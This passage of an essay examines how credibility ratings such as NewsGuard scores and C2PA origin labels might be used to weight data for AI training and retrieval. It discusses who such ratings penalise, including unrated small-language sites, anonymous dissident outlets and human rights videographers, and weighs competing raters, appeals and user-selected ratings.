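Most of the web has no credibility rating, so how developers treat unrated sites may matter more than the scores. If they give these sites full weight, propagandists can escape a bad rating by changing domains. Giving them less weight penalizes honest sites that no one has rated, such as a village newsletter or a retired chemist's page on lead pipes. Sites in small languages are affected most, because raters concentrate on large markets.

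Credibility criteria can also penalize publishers who stay anonymous for their safety. Three of NewsGuard's criteria, worth 17.5 points together, require a site to disclose its owner, the people in charge and its writers. A site run by exiles who fear for their relatives could fail all three and still score 82.5 if it passed everything else. If it also published no corrections, it would drop to 70, below the 75 points at which NewsGuard calls a site generally credible. An analyst might allow for the danger, but a program that applied the criteria across the web probably wouldn't. Dissident sites also move to new addresses when a government blocks the old ones, which makes them look like propagandists trying to escape a rating.

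Origin labels can endanger people who film human rights abuses, because information that proves when and where someone filmed a video can also help the authorities find that person. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film such abuses, examined this risk in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. It also warned that people with old or modified phones might be unable to use the labelling tools, and that audiences could start to disbelieve any footage without a label.

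Content Credentials don't require the photographer's name, and the standard lets editing software remove some details, such as the location, while recording that it has done so. These options offer some protection, but if a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, someone who links one picture to its owner can link the rest. Removing the time and place from a video may keep a protester out of prison, but it also leaves her with a less complete record than a news agency that keeps those details. A developer who gave more weight to complete records would therefore discount her video.

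A developer could treat a missing or incomplete label as no evidence either way. This would protect people who have good reason to withhold details, but it would give spammers the same treatment. Checking claims against other sources could reduce the harm from spam, but the credibility of a video of an event that nobody else filmed would still depend on its label.

### Ways to limit the power

One response to these disputes is that labels already exist in another form. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC that AI outputs are never inherently neutral, because companies have always shaped them. For example, developers pick training text using quality classifiers, which can select against writing from poorer and more rural areas. A published rating might be an improvement, since a newspaper can look up its score but can't easily learn how a classifier graded its articles.

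This refutes the claim that training without ratings would be neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular rating. Existing classifiers also have an advantage over a shared rating, because they differ between developers and their errors don't all affect the same publishers.

Competing raters could restore some variety in how developers treat a site. Suppose each rater has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing an honest site. If four developers rely on the same rater, all four have a 10 percent chance of penalising the site together. If each uses a different rater and the raters' errors are independent, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one developer penalises the site rises to 34 percent. Competition spreads the errors across developers without making them rarer, which still benefits users who can compare chatbots.

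In practice, raters agree too closely for their errors to be independent, since they apply similar standards and rate similar sites. A developer who combines several ratings also has to choose how much each counts, which gives the developer back the power to decide what counts as credible. Competition among raters makes government pressure less effective, because the FTC would have to pursue several companies instead of one, but few small raters could afford to answer a demand like the one NewsGuard received. Raters might also compete by pleasing their customers. For example, a conservative or progressive service could give high marks to the outlets its subscribers already like.

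NewsGuard responds to critics that its criteria are public and that publishers can comment before it rates them. It says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after such exchanges, though some of those changes may have been easy ones that a fabricator could also make. The Free Beacon's experience shows that an outlet can get errors corrected on appeal, at least if it has a reporter available to work on the appeal. Courts have offered less recourse. A federal court dismissed a lawsuit by the left-leaning site Consortium News over its rating, holding that the ratings were protected opinion.

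An appeal to the rater also does not by itself change the ratings a developer uses to train a model. A publisher might win an appeal against a score that the developer copied a year earlier and still uses. To prevent this, the developer would have to disclose which ratings it used, record their version and date for each training run, and apply corrections in the next run. Developers could do this with little effort, since the ratings fit in a small table.

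Origin labels avoid most of these disputes because they leave others to judge credibility, and a developer could use them to discount copies. But someone still has to decide whose signatures to accept, as C2PA does with its trust list. A developer could also favour certain names, or the model could do so by itself, as models already do when they use the outlet's name to choose between news articles. Credibility would then be judged by a company or model without published criteria, instead of by a rater that has them.

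Users could also choose which label to use. This works well in retrieval, where a chatbot could let one person exclude sites that NewsGuard rates below 60 and another use Media Bias/Fact Check or no rating at all. Similarly, the advertising settlements allow an agency to follow a rating when its client asks. The choice would be visible and easy to reverse, though people could use it to shut out everything they disagree with.

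Offering that choice is much harder in pretraining. Filtering or weighting the data produces one model for everybody, and few developers would train a separate large model for each set of ratings. Metadata conditioning could in theory keep the choice open. The developer would put several raters' scores in front of each document during training, and a user would later prompt the model with a high score from the rater they choose. Nobody has shown that this changes which of two conflicting claims a model accepts, and the developer would still have to set a default for users who don't choose a rater.
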